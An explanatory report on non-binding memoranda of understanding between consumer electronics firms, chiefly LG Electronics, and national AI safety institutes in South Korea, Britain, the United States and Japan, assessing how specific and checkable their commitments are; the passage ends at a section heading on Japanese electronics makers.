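# Memoranda of understanding between consumer electronics firms and national AI safety institutes

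## What a memorandum of understanding is and what an AI safety institute does

On 3 June 2025, LG Electronics, the South Korean maker of televisions, home appliances and robots, announced a memorandum of understanding with the Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI), a state research body inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). The Asia Business Daily's *LG Electronics and AI Safety Research Institute Collaborate on Global AI Regulation* gives the memorandum's title in English as a "business agreement for cooperation in responding to global artificial intelligence (AI) regulations".

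A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do together, usually in terms that neither can enforce in court. An AI safety institute is a state-funded body that studies and tests AI systems for risks and usually has no power to license, fine or ban. A company that signs an MoU with an institute and then does nothing therefore normally faces neither a lawsuit nor a penalty from the institute. Whether the company behaves differently after signing depends on the exact terms and on what each party wants from the other.

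### The memorandum as a legal form

University of Cambridge's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)*, a guidance note for staff, warns that the term has no specific meaning in English law, and that any document becomes a contract if it contains an offer, an acceptance, and an intention to create legal relations. English law also requires consideration (each side gives something) and terms definite enough for a judge to apply. Most MoUs lack this intention to create legal relations, because the parties write that they do not mean to be bound. Cambridge's template makes its first three clauses, which set out what the parties hope to do, non-binding and the remaining clauses binding. It also specifies English law as the governing law, in case a foreign court would read the first three clauses differently.

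A contract differs from an MoU mainly in what happens after a breach. If a firm contracts to hand over test data by March and fails to, the other side can sue for damages. According to *MoU vs Agreement* (2024), a fact sheet from the lawyers at Griffith University in Australia, the usual consequence of breaking an MoU is damage to reputation and honour. That sanction is weak if the text is secret, because customers and journalists cannot hold a firm to terms they have not read.

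The state imposes a regulation without firms' signatures, a public authority enforces it, and every firm within its scope has to comply. A unilateral pledge is looser than a regulation or an MoU because the company writes it alone, can change it without anyone's agreement, and gets no commitment in return. An MoU at least has a second party, whose staff have some reason to keep asking whether the plan was carried out.

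Parts of an MoU can be binding even if the rest is not. LexisNexis' *MOU meaning*, a lawyers' glossary entry, lists confidentiality, intellectual property, costs and governing law among the clauses that drafters often make enforceable. Confidentiality matters most here because institute staff who examine an unreleased product will see trade secrets. Data protection law applies to any personal data the parties share, whether or not the memorandum is binding. The parties can also sign separate contracts under the MoU, for example to fund a project or transfer a dataset, each of which binds on its own terms.

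An MoU is somewhat more likely to create legal liability under Korean law than under English law. Sean Hayes, a foreign attorney at the firm IPG Legal, writes on LexBlog that Korean courts look at the substance of an MoU and give its title little weight. They have also awarded damages against parties who led the other side on and then broke off talks without justification, under a duty of good faith that an express "non-binding" clause does not automatically remove. English courts, by contrast, generally refuse to enforce an agreement to negotiate in good faith. Hayes is advising foreign investors on commercial deals with a price, a scope and a timetable. A plan to cooperate on safety research rarely involves a price or a loss that a court could measure, so it is probably very different from the cases he describes. For memoranda between states, the South Korean government also does not treat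 the title as decisive. In answers published by the Council of Europe, it said that it tries to keep the title for non-binding texts but has signed binding ones under it, including a working-holiday agreement with Denmark.

Outside partners often press for an MoU to avoid the time and effort of a full agreement, according to Griffith's lawyers, who add that the saving may be small. Some partners expect one as an early step, and Cambridge's guidance describes the document as mainly "a symbolic and diplomatic tool". A company gains a public link with a state body without exposing itself to damages, and it can withdraw. An institute that cannot compel anybody gains an introduction to engineers and products it would otherwise not see. Both can start before they know which work will be useful. Cambridge's guidance also tells departments not to rely on an MoU for formal working arrangements, and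 to use a contract wherever money or intellectual property is at stake.

### What AI safety institutes are

The model for AI safety institutes came from Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus its work on the most advanced AI models. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as one type of institute, a technical government body that is limited to the safety of advanced AI and has no regulatory powers.

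AI safety institutes mainly evaluate models. They test, for example, whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether it can act for long stretches without supervision, and whether determined users can get round its safeguards. Testing by an outside body before the developer releases the model is called pre-deployment evaluation. The institutes also do research, help draft standards and guidelines, and coordinate with each other. The balance of these activities varies between institutes, and Japan's announced at the outset that it would not carry out research and development itself.

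The institutes also differed greatly in size in 2024. Araujo and colleagues report that the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. In October 2026, the British government promised its institute a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

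Araujo and colleagues see the institutes' lack of regulatory power as partly an advantage, because it kept them small, quick and out of political fights. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which evaluates models much as the institutes do but also has regulatory power.

South Korea joined early, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. There, ten countries and the EU endorsed such institutes in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea. They named tasks the institutes might share, including exchanging information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together, and said they aimed to form an international network. The network's first meeting was set for San Francisco that November. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington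 think tank CSIS, noted that the Seoul text defined no specific goals or mechanisms for the network. According to the OECD, South Korea has since given its institute a legal basis in the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026.

### Access, and the changes of name

An unreleased model runs on its developer's own computers, so institute staff can test it only if the developer gives them access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to demand access and relies on the companies' goodwill. Politico reported that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days. If they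 had not, the British government could have done little short of passing a law.

Araujo and colleagues think that being part of a government has probably strengthened the institutes' bargaining position, because a company that refuses to cooperate may bring tougher rules on itself. That pressure is presumably weaker when ministers show no interest in legislating. Araujo and colleagues also report a concern that officials who depend on companies for access may go easy on them, and that a comfortable voluntary arrangement may reduce the demand for binding rules.

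An institute's mission can change too, and a partner under a non-binding MoU would normally have no claim if it did. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute (UK AISI under either name). Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech and would gain a team working with the interior ministry on criminal misuse. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that security had been the focus from the start, but the institute had earlier invited grant applications on the social questions it was now giving up. The loss of work on bias matters to consumer electronics firms because a television's voice assistant is more likely to misunderstand some accents than to help someone make a chemical weapon.

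The American institute has been renamed twice. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that on 29 September 2026 the president made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, and by late October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the Commerce Department, but *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, said that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office. ABC News ran the same story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which described the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. The lack of publication matters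 for voluntary agreements because outsiders learn little from tests whose results are kept internal. A House committee had advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Frontier developers and product makers

The institutes developed around frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. LG Electronics, by contrast, builds AI, either its own or bought in, into consumer goods. In August 2026 it announced that it was adding home robots to its range of industrial and commercial robots (LG Electronics, 2026).

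An institute wants a frontier developer to give it access to its model, preferably before release and with enough freedom to test it hard. A product maker often cannot offer that, because if the language model in its television comes from a supplier, only the supplier can open it up for inspection. The product maker can instead share what it learns after the sale. It can supply product data, such as logs of commands that an assistant misunderstood. Its repair and customer service staff have deployment experience, meaning they know how people actually use the product, including children and people who have not read the manual. It can also provide test cases that testers could not easily invent from a chat window, such as a robot that has to stop when a toddler steps in front of it.

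There is a good argument that the institutes need this material. Araujo and colleagues cite critics at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who argue that testing a model in isolation cannot show its effects in every setting where people will use it. A product maker has access to some of those settings. It also has less to fear, and perhaps less to gain, from an institute than a frontier developer does, because other authorities police product safety and have real powers to do so.

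### What the parties usually promise

Commitments in these agreements tend to fall into four areas. *Joint research* means that both sides contribute staff, data or equipment to answer a technical question. *Risk assessment* means identifying how a particular system could cause harm and judging how likely and how serious each harm is. *Regulatory alignment* covers both bringing a firm's products and paperwork into line with AI laws and standards and taking part in writing those rules. The worry about cosy relations with industry applies most to the rule-writing. *Internal governance* refers to the committees, reviews and sign-offs by which a firm decides whether to ship an AI product.

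In each area, a promise can be almost empty or quite demanding. The examples below are invented.

| Area | Vague wording (invented) | Specific wording (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research | The parties will explore opportunities for research on trustworthy AI. | By 31 March the firm will give the institute 5,000 anonymised voice commands that its televisions misread. The institute will publish a test built from them by 30 September. |
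| Risk assessment | The parties will cooperate on the safety of AI products. | Before the home robot goes on sale, institute staff will spend ten working days trying to make it ignore its stop command. The firm will answer each finding in writing within 30 days. |
| Regulatory alignment | The parties will exchange views on regulatory trends. | By 1 June the firm will classify its AI appliances under the EU AI Act. The institute will return written comments within six weeks. |
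| Internal governance | The firm will foster a culture of responsible AI. | No product with a new AI function will ship until the firm's risk committee has signed an assessment. Each January the firm's auditors will send the institute a list of exceptions. |

Legal caution explains some of the vagueness in real MoUs. Griffith's lawyers advise that a non-binding MoU should keep to words like "may", "propose" and "discuss", because a court might take "shall" or "must" as a sign of a contract. But a non-binding MoU can still be specific. Two parties can state that nothing in the document is enforceable and also that they intend to test a named robot for ten days in May. If they leave that out, either they do not yet know what they want to do or they would rather not be held to it, and a reader usually cannot tell which.

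Five questions separate the two columns of the table, and they work for any agreement, binding or not:

1. Who acts? "The parties" is a poor answer, because each can wait for the other.
2. What do they do? It should be something an outsider could recognise as done or not done.
3. By when?
4. Who checks? The firm itself, the institute, and an independent auditor are answers of very different strength.
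5. What follows if it is not done?

Even the specific wordings in the table don't include an answer to the fifth question. A non-binding agreement can still include one, such as a right for the institute to announce publicly that a deadline has passed.

The memorandum that the American and British governments signed in 2024 to link their two institutes is an example of a text that is only partly specific. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the institutes intended to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. That gives two named actors and a definite task, but the announcement includes no date for the test, no one to check that it took place, and no consequence if it did not.

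## LG Electronics and the Korea AI Safety Institute, June 2025

Neither LG Electronics nor the Korea AISI appears to have published the text of the memorandum that LG announced on 3 June 2025. In July 2026, LG Electronics' *Policies & Reports* web page had documents on batteries, conflict minerals and tax, but not the memorandum. Outsiders therefore have to rely on press coverage of the announcement and a few lines that LG published eight months later. The full text could be more specific than the announcement. But companies like to announce the impressive parts of an agreement, so LG would probably have mentioned a promise to hand over a product for testing by a certain date, unless the product was still secret.

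### What LG announced

Samsu Lee, LG's chief strategy officer, and Myungjoo Kim, the institute's head, signed the memorandum. Going by the title, they agreed to cooperate in responding to AI regulation around the world. The rest of The Asia Business Daily's account covers LG's plans to speed up its work on the safety of the AI in its products and services, and its hopes of opening communication channels with AI bodies in major countries and with working groups under international organisations. LG also hoped to work with the institute in responding to rules such as the EU AI Act.

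The newspaper quoted Lee but not Kim. It reported what LG wanted from the agreement, but not what the institute expected in return or whether LG had offered any data, staff time or access to products. LG also linked the agreement to its AI slogan, "empathetic intelligence", one pillar of which is "responsible intelligence", but the slogan doesn't commit the company to anything.

### What the commitments amount to

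The announcement describes no joint research. The closest it comes is a plan to speed up safety work, which LG could carry out entirely with its own engineers. The announcement assigns no one a research task, so there is little point in asking when work is due, who would check it, or what would happen if it weren't done.

LG was slightly more specific about risk assessment, saying that the work would concern the AI in its own products and services, but it didn't say which ones. LG makes televisions, washing machines, a hub that controls other home devices, and robots, and these can go wrong in very different ways. LG also didn't say who would do the assessing. Institute staff could test a product in their own laboratory, comment on LG's test methods, or give a talk to LG's engineers, and LG could describe any of these as collaboration on safety. The announcement included no date for any of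 them, no one to check that they happened, and no consequence if they didn't.

Regulatory alignment is the most concrete of the four areas, which fits the title. The two parties are to open channels to foreign and international bodies and respond jointly to named rules. An outsider could in principle find out whether a channel exists, but "respond" could cover anything from reading a draft guideline together to lobbying against it. The parties announced no deadline of their own. The laws have deadlines, enforcement authorities and penalties, but these would apply to LG even without the memorandum.

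Lee's statement is the only material on internal governance, and it describes only what LG would do. Lee promised that the company would "strengthen the planning and development processes for AI products and services", manage data protection and AI ethics responsibly, and offer customers "differentiated AI experiences". The promise has no date and no one outside LG to check it.

The governance promise was also not new. In January 2024 the company's appliance division obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. In a Korean press release, LG전자 *‘책임 있는 AI 기술 활용’ 국제표준 인증 획득* (2024), the division's president at the time, Ryu Jae-cheol, promised to strengthen the planning and development processes for AI products and services, to manage data protection and AI ethics responsibly, and to give customers a differentiated experience that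 they could enjoy without worry. Lee made the same promises in the same order more than sixteen months later. Most likely, a press officer reused the old quotation. If so, the governance promise is no evidence of what LG and the institute negotiated, and LG was already committed to it.

The older certificate also provided a better outside check than the June 2025 announcement. The Korean Standards Association issued it and could have refused to, while the announcement gave the institute no comparable approval to withhold. According to The Asia Business Daily, assessors look at a company's AI policy, how it assesses and treats risks, how it studies the impact of its systems, and how it complies with ethical and regulatory requirements. A management system certificate shows that a company has procedures, but it provides very little evidence about whether a particular washing machine is safe.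 This one also covered only the appliance division.

### Why a strategy officer signed

The title and the signatory both suggest that LG mainly wanted help with foreign regulation. LG's signatory was a strategy officer, who deals with questions like where the company can sell and what a new law will cost it. If the purpose had been to test products or run experiments, the head of technology or quality would probably have signed. Executives with those jobs represented LG in later agreements with other partners.

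Lee may simply have been the executive in charge of the subject. LG Electronics' chart of its AI ethics organisation includes its "CSO", presumably the same chief strategy officer, along with the AI Office that leads the company's AI governance. Wanting help with regulation is also a respectable motive. If the EU requires a maker to document risks and keep logs, a company that understands the requirement may well build a safer product than one that guesses.

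The Korea AISI belongs to the international network of institutes that governments planned at the Seoul summit in 2024. Like a law firm, it can explain the text of a foreign law, but it can also ask its counterparts abroad how officials intend to apply the law. For an exporter that sells appliances in Europe and North America, an MoU is an inexpensive way to get this information early, which could prevent a redesign.

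The benefits to the institute are less clear. It could learn from LG how engineers turn legal duties into checklists, which would be useful if ministers asked it for advice on South Korea's AI law. It could get product data and repair records that a frontier developer doesn't have. It could also show the government that a major Korean company finds it useful, which probably matters to a young institute that depends on state money. But LG announced no obligation to provide any of these benefits. The institute also risks becoming a free compliance adviser to a large exporter, with less time for more widely useful research.

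### What changed at LG Electronics

The fullest account of what happened next is in the *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025*, which LG AI Research published on 19 February 2026. The report includes a two-page case study on LG Electronics. LG AI Research is a separate affiliate of the LG group and develops the group's EXAONE language models.

According to the case study, since signing the memorandum LG Electronics "continuously enhances risk-tier-based guidance and internal processes". Risk-tier-based guidance means instructions to staff that are stricter for products in higher risk categories. Nobody outside the company can check whether the guidance improved without seeing the versions from before and after June 2025, and the case study doesn't show which part of any improvement came from the institute. LG also credits its policies on regulation, risk management and physical safety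 to collaboration with the institute, LG AI Research and a working group of ethics officers from across the LG group.

LG Electronics first classifies an AI system as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk. It then determines its own legal role, such as provider or importer. Finally, it reviews the system over its whole life, including the model, the data, the quality checks and the terms offered to users. LG has built checklists for this process into its mandatory development workflow, and they vary by development stage, country and the company's role. If staff follow the checklists, this is a real change in how LG makes products.

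How much of it is due to the memorandum? The dates give some help:

- August 2024: LG Electronics sets up a company-wide Responsible AI task force.
- February 2025: it publicises its responsible AI policies.
- June 2025: it signs the memorandum with the institute.
- August 2025: it applies the risk management framework to its company-wide development system.
- September 2025: it introduces guidelines on how staff may describe AI in marketing.
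- November 2025: it makes responsible AI training mandatory for staff in South Korea.

Three of the steps came within six months of the signing, so the institute could have influenced them. But the task force had already been at work for ten months, and a company as large as LG probably can't design, approve and install a new step in its development system in the two months between June and August. Most of the design work therefore likely predates the agreement. The risk categories are those of the EU AI Act, and South Korea's AI Basic Act was due to take effect in January 2026, so LG would almost certainly have needed a process like this even without the memorandum. The institute may have given small but useful help in interpreting a category or settling a difficult case.

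The case study gives a before-and-after measurement for only one step, the marketing guidelines. They are meant to prevent "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates the AI in a product. Committees in each business division grade products by how advanced the technology is, from fixed rules to AI agents, and by how far the product adapts to personal data. LG writes that the guidelines cut the time for legal review from about two weeks to three days, but it doesn't credit the institute with the faster review. Customers may also get more honest advertising.

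The best evidence that the memorandum had an effect is LG's foreign contacts. In June 2025 LG hoped to open channels to AI bodies abroad. In the case study it reports having "official liaison channels" to AI safety bodies in Japan, North America, the EU and South-East Asia, which it uses to keep up with changes in regulation. The institute is an obvious candidate to have made the introductions, but LG doesn't say that it did. LG also gives no names, meeting dates or examples of decisions that changed because of something it heard.

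LG's affiliates also had their own international contacts. Before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, LG AI Research had taken part in 24 international discussions on AI governance, including the Seoul summit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'*. LG AI Research counted more than 30 Korean and international meetings in 2025. Crediting the institute with LG's foreign contacts would require separating the introductions it made from the contacts LG made itself.

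Through the AI Home Appliance Alliance, which works with South Korea's industry ministry, LG Electronics also leads discussions on "regulatory flexibility" and on a standard way to grade the AI in appliances. A company that asks for flexibility usually wants lighter duties or more freedom in how it meets them. LG may have good reasons, since a rule designed for a chatbot can make little sense for a refrigerator. But LG is also trying to shape the rules that it and the institute agreed to respond to, and the published material doesn't indicate whether the institute helps with that.

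The case study contains no joint test, dataset or paper by LG Electronics and the institute, and neither do the company's announcements of its annual sustainability reports. LG Electronics' *LG’s Latest Sustainability Report Highlights Progress Toward 2030 Environmental Goal* (2025) came out five weeks after the signing and didn't mention the agreement, but it was mostly about emissions and recycling in 2024. In July 2026, LG Electronics (2026) announced the next report and highlighted its new section on responsible AI, which included the company's principles and governance framework, but again didn't mention the institute. This second omission is slightly stronger evidence that there had been no joint work, because a company that had tested a product with a state institute would have had good reason to publicise it. However, the announcements are only summaries, and research can take longer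 than a year.

### The risk figures belong to an affiliate

The most impressive figures in the 2026 accountability report describe LG AI Research's own projects. Since 2024 the lab has put its AI projects through an AI Ethical Impact Assessment. The project team first answers a survey, then turns possible problems into concrete risk scenarios and works out a remedy for each, with a priority, a person in charge and a deadline. At the end of the project, the lab records whether the team has implemented each remedy.

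This is much closer to a specific commitment than anything LG announced in June 2025, because it requires someone to do a definite thing by a definite date. Its weakness is that the lab does the checking itself.

In 2025 the lab assessed about 60 projects and identified 219 potential risks. About 60% of these concerned data, such as training data that didn't represent the people or situations the system would encounter. Teams implemented remedies for 82% of the risks, up from 81% the year before. The lab's percentages for each type of risk imply that teams dealt with 180 risks and left 39 open, 19 of them about data. The lab attributes the open risks mainly to postponed projects and to remedies moved to a later phase or a follow-up project.

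LG AI Research's previous annual report recorded 229 risks across 70 projects, so the number of risks per project rose from about 3.3 to 3.7. This could mean that the projects became riskier, that the teams looked harder, or that the mix of projects changed. A count of identified risks is a poor measure of safety because a low count can also mean that a team didn't look for them.

None of this can count as a result of the memorandum. The assessments began in 2024, and the completion rate barely changed afterwards. LG Electronics signed the agreement, but LG AI Research, a different company, carried out the assessments on its own research. LG AI Research plans to redesign the assessment from 2026, citing two years of experience, feedback from project teams, and the European and Korean laws. The IEEE Standards Association's *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities* repeats the 2025 figures,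 but it summarizes the lab's report and does not check them independently.

Unclear roles and responsibilities made up 14% of the risks in 2025, up from 8% in 2024. LG AI Research connects the rise with its growing number of outside partnerships, which made teams pay more attention to who was responsible for what. A memorandum that assigns everything to "the parties" also leaves each party's role unclear.

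LG AI Research also tests its language models for safety, and an outside body would add something to that work too. The lab listed 226 kinds of risk, including 60 that arise from Korean history, law and politics, which foreign developers might overlook. Each kind of risk has five criteria, and a model's answer fails if it violates any of them. The lab used this list to build a test with 2,260 items, on which its own model K-EXAONE scored 96.1% and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5%.

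The lab presents this test under the heading "Independent Validation", but the test wasn't independent. The lab wrote the list of risks, built the test and trained the winning model, partly on weaknesses it had found with that list. The result may well be accurate, and the attention to Korean subjects is sensible. A state institute would provide much stronger evidence if it wrote its own questions and ran them on K-EXAONE without showing them to the lab first.

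LG Electronics has a similar problem with a certificate that the case study mentions alongside the memorandum. Its home hub, ThinQ ON, obtained an AI ethics certification from the IEEE, an international engineering association, for accountability, privacy, transparency and the control of bias. The assessor was another LG company, LG AI Research. It had signed a contract with the IEEE's standards arm in April 2025, shortly before the memorandum, to operate the certification programme, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Selected as Ethics Certification Partner*. The assessors had to apply the IEEE's criteria, which is better than inventing their own, but they still had an interest in the outcome.

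Later results could be just as easy to misattribute, because ETRI, the institute's parent body, signed a separate agreement with LG AI Research in October 2025. Anything the two organizations publish together will fall under that agreement unless they say otherwise.

### LG's more specific agreements

LG companies have made agreements whose results outsiders can check. In May 2024, LG AI Research agreed with UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, to create a free online course on AI ethics, according to the lab's *LG and UNESCO to Create an AI Ethics Platform Together*. By early 2026, the partners had selected more than 120 examples of good practice from 37 countries for the course and planned to release it in the first half of the year. LG AI Research's *LG and UNESCO Globally Launch the Global MOOC on Ethics of AI* describes the launch they then held in Seoul. It is unclear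 whether the course will change how anyone builds AI.

LG Electronics' own later agreements are also more definite than the one with the institute:

| Partner and date | LG's representative | Main task | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea AISI, June 2025 | Chief strategy officer | Respond jointly to global AI regulation | Very little |
| Seoul National University, December 2025 | Chief technology officer | Set up a research centre for AI security | Whether the centre opens and what it publishes |
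| Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement, November 2026 | Head of quality management | Build a safety evaluation system for humanoid robots and seek pilot certification | Whether LG's robot gets the certificate |
| South Korea's industry ministry, December 2026 | Chief executive | Produce and release robot training data | Whether 60,000 hours of data appear, free of charge |

The university agreement is also an MoU. Financial News' *'Let's Build a Safe AI Ecosystem'* (2025) reports that Byoung-Hoon Kim, LG's chief technology officer, signed it to set up a "Secured AI Research Center" on the Seoul campus. LG made Lim Hyojun, the head of its Next-Generation Computing Research Institute, responsible for reviewing and coordinating the projects, according to The Asia Business Daily, so a professor whose project has stalled knows whom to contact at LG. Security research is narrower than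 AI safety, because it deals mainly with attackers and much less with products that fail when used as intended.

The robot agreement, with a public agency that promotes the robot industry, comes closest to what one might have wanted from the memorandum with the Korea AISI. 황 (2026) reported in *LG전자, 한국로봇산업진흥원과 휴머노이드 로봇 품질 경쟁력 강화* that the two would build a system for evaluating how safe and usable humanoid robots are, and would work on national and international standards. LG will help the agency's safety certification centre set up its evaluation system. It also plans to put robots including CLOiD, a humanoid it developed, through a South Korean pilot safety certification. The idea is to involve the agency early in development, when it is still fairly cheap to change a design.

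LG submits a named robot and the agency evaluates it. These roles are clear, and having the agency do the checking is an improvement on the 2025 announcement. There is no reported date for the certification, and LG only "plans" to pursue it. The consequence of failure is also unclear, since the reported terms don't require LG to keep an uncertified robot off the market. LG is helping to build the system that will evaluate its own robot. The agency probably needs a manufacturer's expertise, because few others know how humanoid robots fall. But a manufacturer can steer a test towards what its robot does well, so it would help if the agency published the criteria and let a competitor comment on them.

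One reason LG is so much more specific about a robot is physical danger. Home appliances stay where people put them, but robots move around (전, 2026, *가전은 놓고 쓰지만 로봇은 돌아다닌다...LG전자, ‘안전 검증’ 나선다*). A humanoid that shares a kitchen with a family can hit someone, and engineers know how to start measuring that risk. It is harder to say what would count as a pass for the AI in a whole range of appliances. LG also has a commercial reason, since the agreement's title is about "quality competitiveness" and a safety certificate helps to sell a robot to a nervous customer. Help with foreign regulation has commercial value too, but LG can benefit from it without showing anyone the result.

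Under its December 2026 partnership with the industry ministry, LG will open its robot data factory to start-ups and universities, and together they will produce 60,000 hours of recorded movements and release them free, according to 안 (2026), in *로봇 상용화 지원사격"…LG전자 6만시간 개방·정부 전주기 전략 시동*. The government will support the work with standards and a wider strategy for robot data. The partnership is meant to get robots onto the market faster, and safety is at most a by-product. But it shows that LG is willing to give a government partner a public target and share valuable data. LG could have offered the Korea AISI something similar on a smaller scale, such as a few thousand anonymised commands that its televisions had misunderstood.

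## What other companies have agreed with the Korean and Japanese institutes

The Korea AISI offered Korean companies help with foreign regulation from its first day, so the purpose of the LG memorandum was not LG's idea alone. At the opening ceremony on 27 November 2024, Myungjoo Kim told reporters that the institute would make sure Korean AI companies faced no obstacles abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Kim also hoped that South Korea's AI law, which the National Assembly had not yet passed, would be compatible with the EU AI Act. The institute had eight staff at the time, on loan from ETRI, and planned to grow to about 30. With so few people, it could offer advice much more easily than laboratory testing.

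### The Korean consortium

At the same ceremony, 24 companies, universities and research bodies formed an AI Safety Consortium around the institute and signed an MoU to work together on research, policy and evaluation. The Korea Times (2024) named the internet companies Naver and Kakao, the telecoms operator KT and three universities among the first members. None of these six makes consumer electronics. The institute's own description lists no members, so it is unclear whether any electronics maker belongs.

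Korea AISI's *Domestic and International Collaboration on AI Safety* describes the consortium as a set of small projects, in each of which a few members work closely together. The institute would pass on AI safety news from abroad and bring the members' findings to discussions of national and international rules. Under a proposed arrangement, the consortium would also advise the government and receive policy guidance in return, so companies would be advising on rules they may later have to follow.

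Kim said that each company and university had presented what it could contribute. That is a better start than a general promise to cooperate, but the institute's page lists neither these contributions nor any finished project, dataset or paper. Kim also promised that members would share solutions so that safety rules did not become obstacles. LG later agreed to something similar on its own, and may have wanted access to the institute that it didn't have to share with competitors.

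From July 2025, the month after LG signed, the institute worked with IST, an American research group outside industry, on an "AI Risk Map" that sorts risks by their causes, the stage at which they arise and the people or systems responsible. This task is more definite than its work with companies, and outsiders can at least check whether the map is published.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in South Korea

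The Korea AISI signed an MoU with OpenAI on 16 June 2026. They agreed to share knowledge of evaluation methods and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for high-risk fields, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). They will also exchange technical information to develop tests that suit the Korean language and society, and work towards evaluation standards that other countries could use.

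The Korean part is probably the most useful. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Korean, and a translated test will miss harms that depend on Korean law or history. LG AI Research's safety test already covered Korean risks, so the institute wouldn't have to start from nothing.

When signed, the agreement with OpenAI was no more specific about deadlines than LG's. DigitalToday reported that the two sides would settle the tasks and schedule in later talks. The announcement did not provide for anyone to check the work, or for any consequence if the talks failed.

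Sharing methods is also different from giving testers access to a model. South Korea's science ministry gained access to OpenAI's latest models in May by joining a separate OpenAI programme for governments, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. That access therefore didn't result from the June memorandum.

The ministry, rather than the institute, signed the MoU with Anthropic and announced it on 17 June 2026. Under it, the Korea AISI and Anthropic are to cooperate on safety evaluations of AI models and of autonomous agents, which carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. DigitalToday reported that this would include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The partners will also look for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, including in the financial sector, and exchange information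 on threats.

This is closer to actual testing than the agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) describes the institute's part as evaluating the safety of models in Korean. But the announcements don't specify a model, a date, whether testing would happen before release, or whether anyone would publish the results.

The cybersecurity half arose from the ministry's fear that Mythos, an Anthropic model, could undermine existing security systems. Kim and a vice minister met Anthropic on 11 May to discuss the model. Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* reported that the ministry asked the company for information that would help it deal with vulnerabilities in advance. A month later, the ministry had an MoU that covered the subject. By contrast, nobody has reported what the Korea AISI wanted from LG.

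Anthropic also had commercial reasons to sign. It opened its Seoul office that week and presented the MoU as support for public-sector use of AI. In the same announcement, it said that LG CNS, the LG group's IT services company, would deploy its Claude model across the group, and that Samsung's IT arm was providing it to Samsung Electronics staff. A good Korean-language evaluation of Claude would therefore be useful to electronics firms that had no part in the agreement.

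Press reports on the two agreements quote or picture officials but don't say who signed. OpenAI's spokesman was its head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, not a safety researcher. That is a reason not to read too much into LG's choice of a strategy officer, since companies often leave government relations to policy staff regardless of what their engineers later do.

Neither announcement included test results, and neither agreement covers models made by Korean companies. A test of a Korean model would have to be arranged another way, perhaps through the consortium, whose MoU includes evaluation. However, the institute doesn't describe any requirement for members to provide a model.

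### The Japanese memoranda

The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) had earlier signed a "memorandum of cooperation" with each of the same two developers. Anthropic's *Opening our Tokyo office* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to Tokyo to sign in October 2025. The agreement with OpenAI followed on 29 May 2026, and Japan AISI's notice doesn't name the signatories.

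Both are mostly agreements to talk. The institute will exchange information with Anthropic on "methods for companies to evaluate capabilities, limitations, and risks of AI models", according to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025). In that wording, the companies do the evaluating. The summary in Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026) adds cybersecurity and safety in particular industries, but the stated aim is only to "explore opportunities for cooperation", which a single meeting would satisfy.

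As of August 2026, *活動(International)*, Japan AISI's list of its international activities, showed the signings of its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic but no evaluation carried out under either. It did list evaluation reports from joint tests with other countries' institutes. The OpenAI memorandum was only about three months old, but the Anthropic one had been in place for ten months.

*AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), Japan AISI's annual report, noted that the British and American institutes were evaluating models together with companies and that Japan still needed to find ways to do so. The institute wrote this five months after signing with Anthropic. It had about 30 staff, including part-timers, and estimated that the UK AISI had 200. It also complained of a shortage of AI specialists and limits on public-sector pay. In December 2025, the government had decided to double the institute's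 staff immediately. The lack of published tests may therefore reflect the institute's limited capacity more than any reluctance at Anthropic.

### How Japanese electronics makers take part

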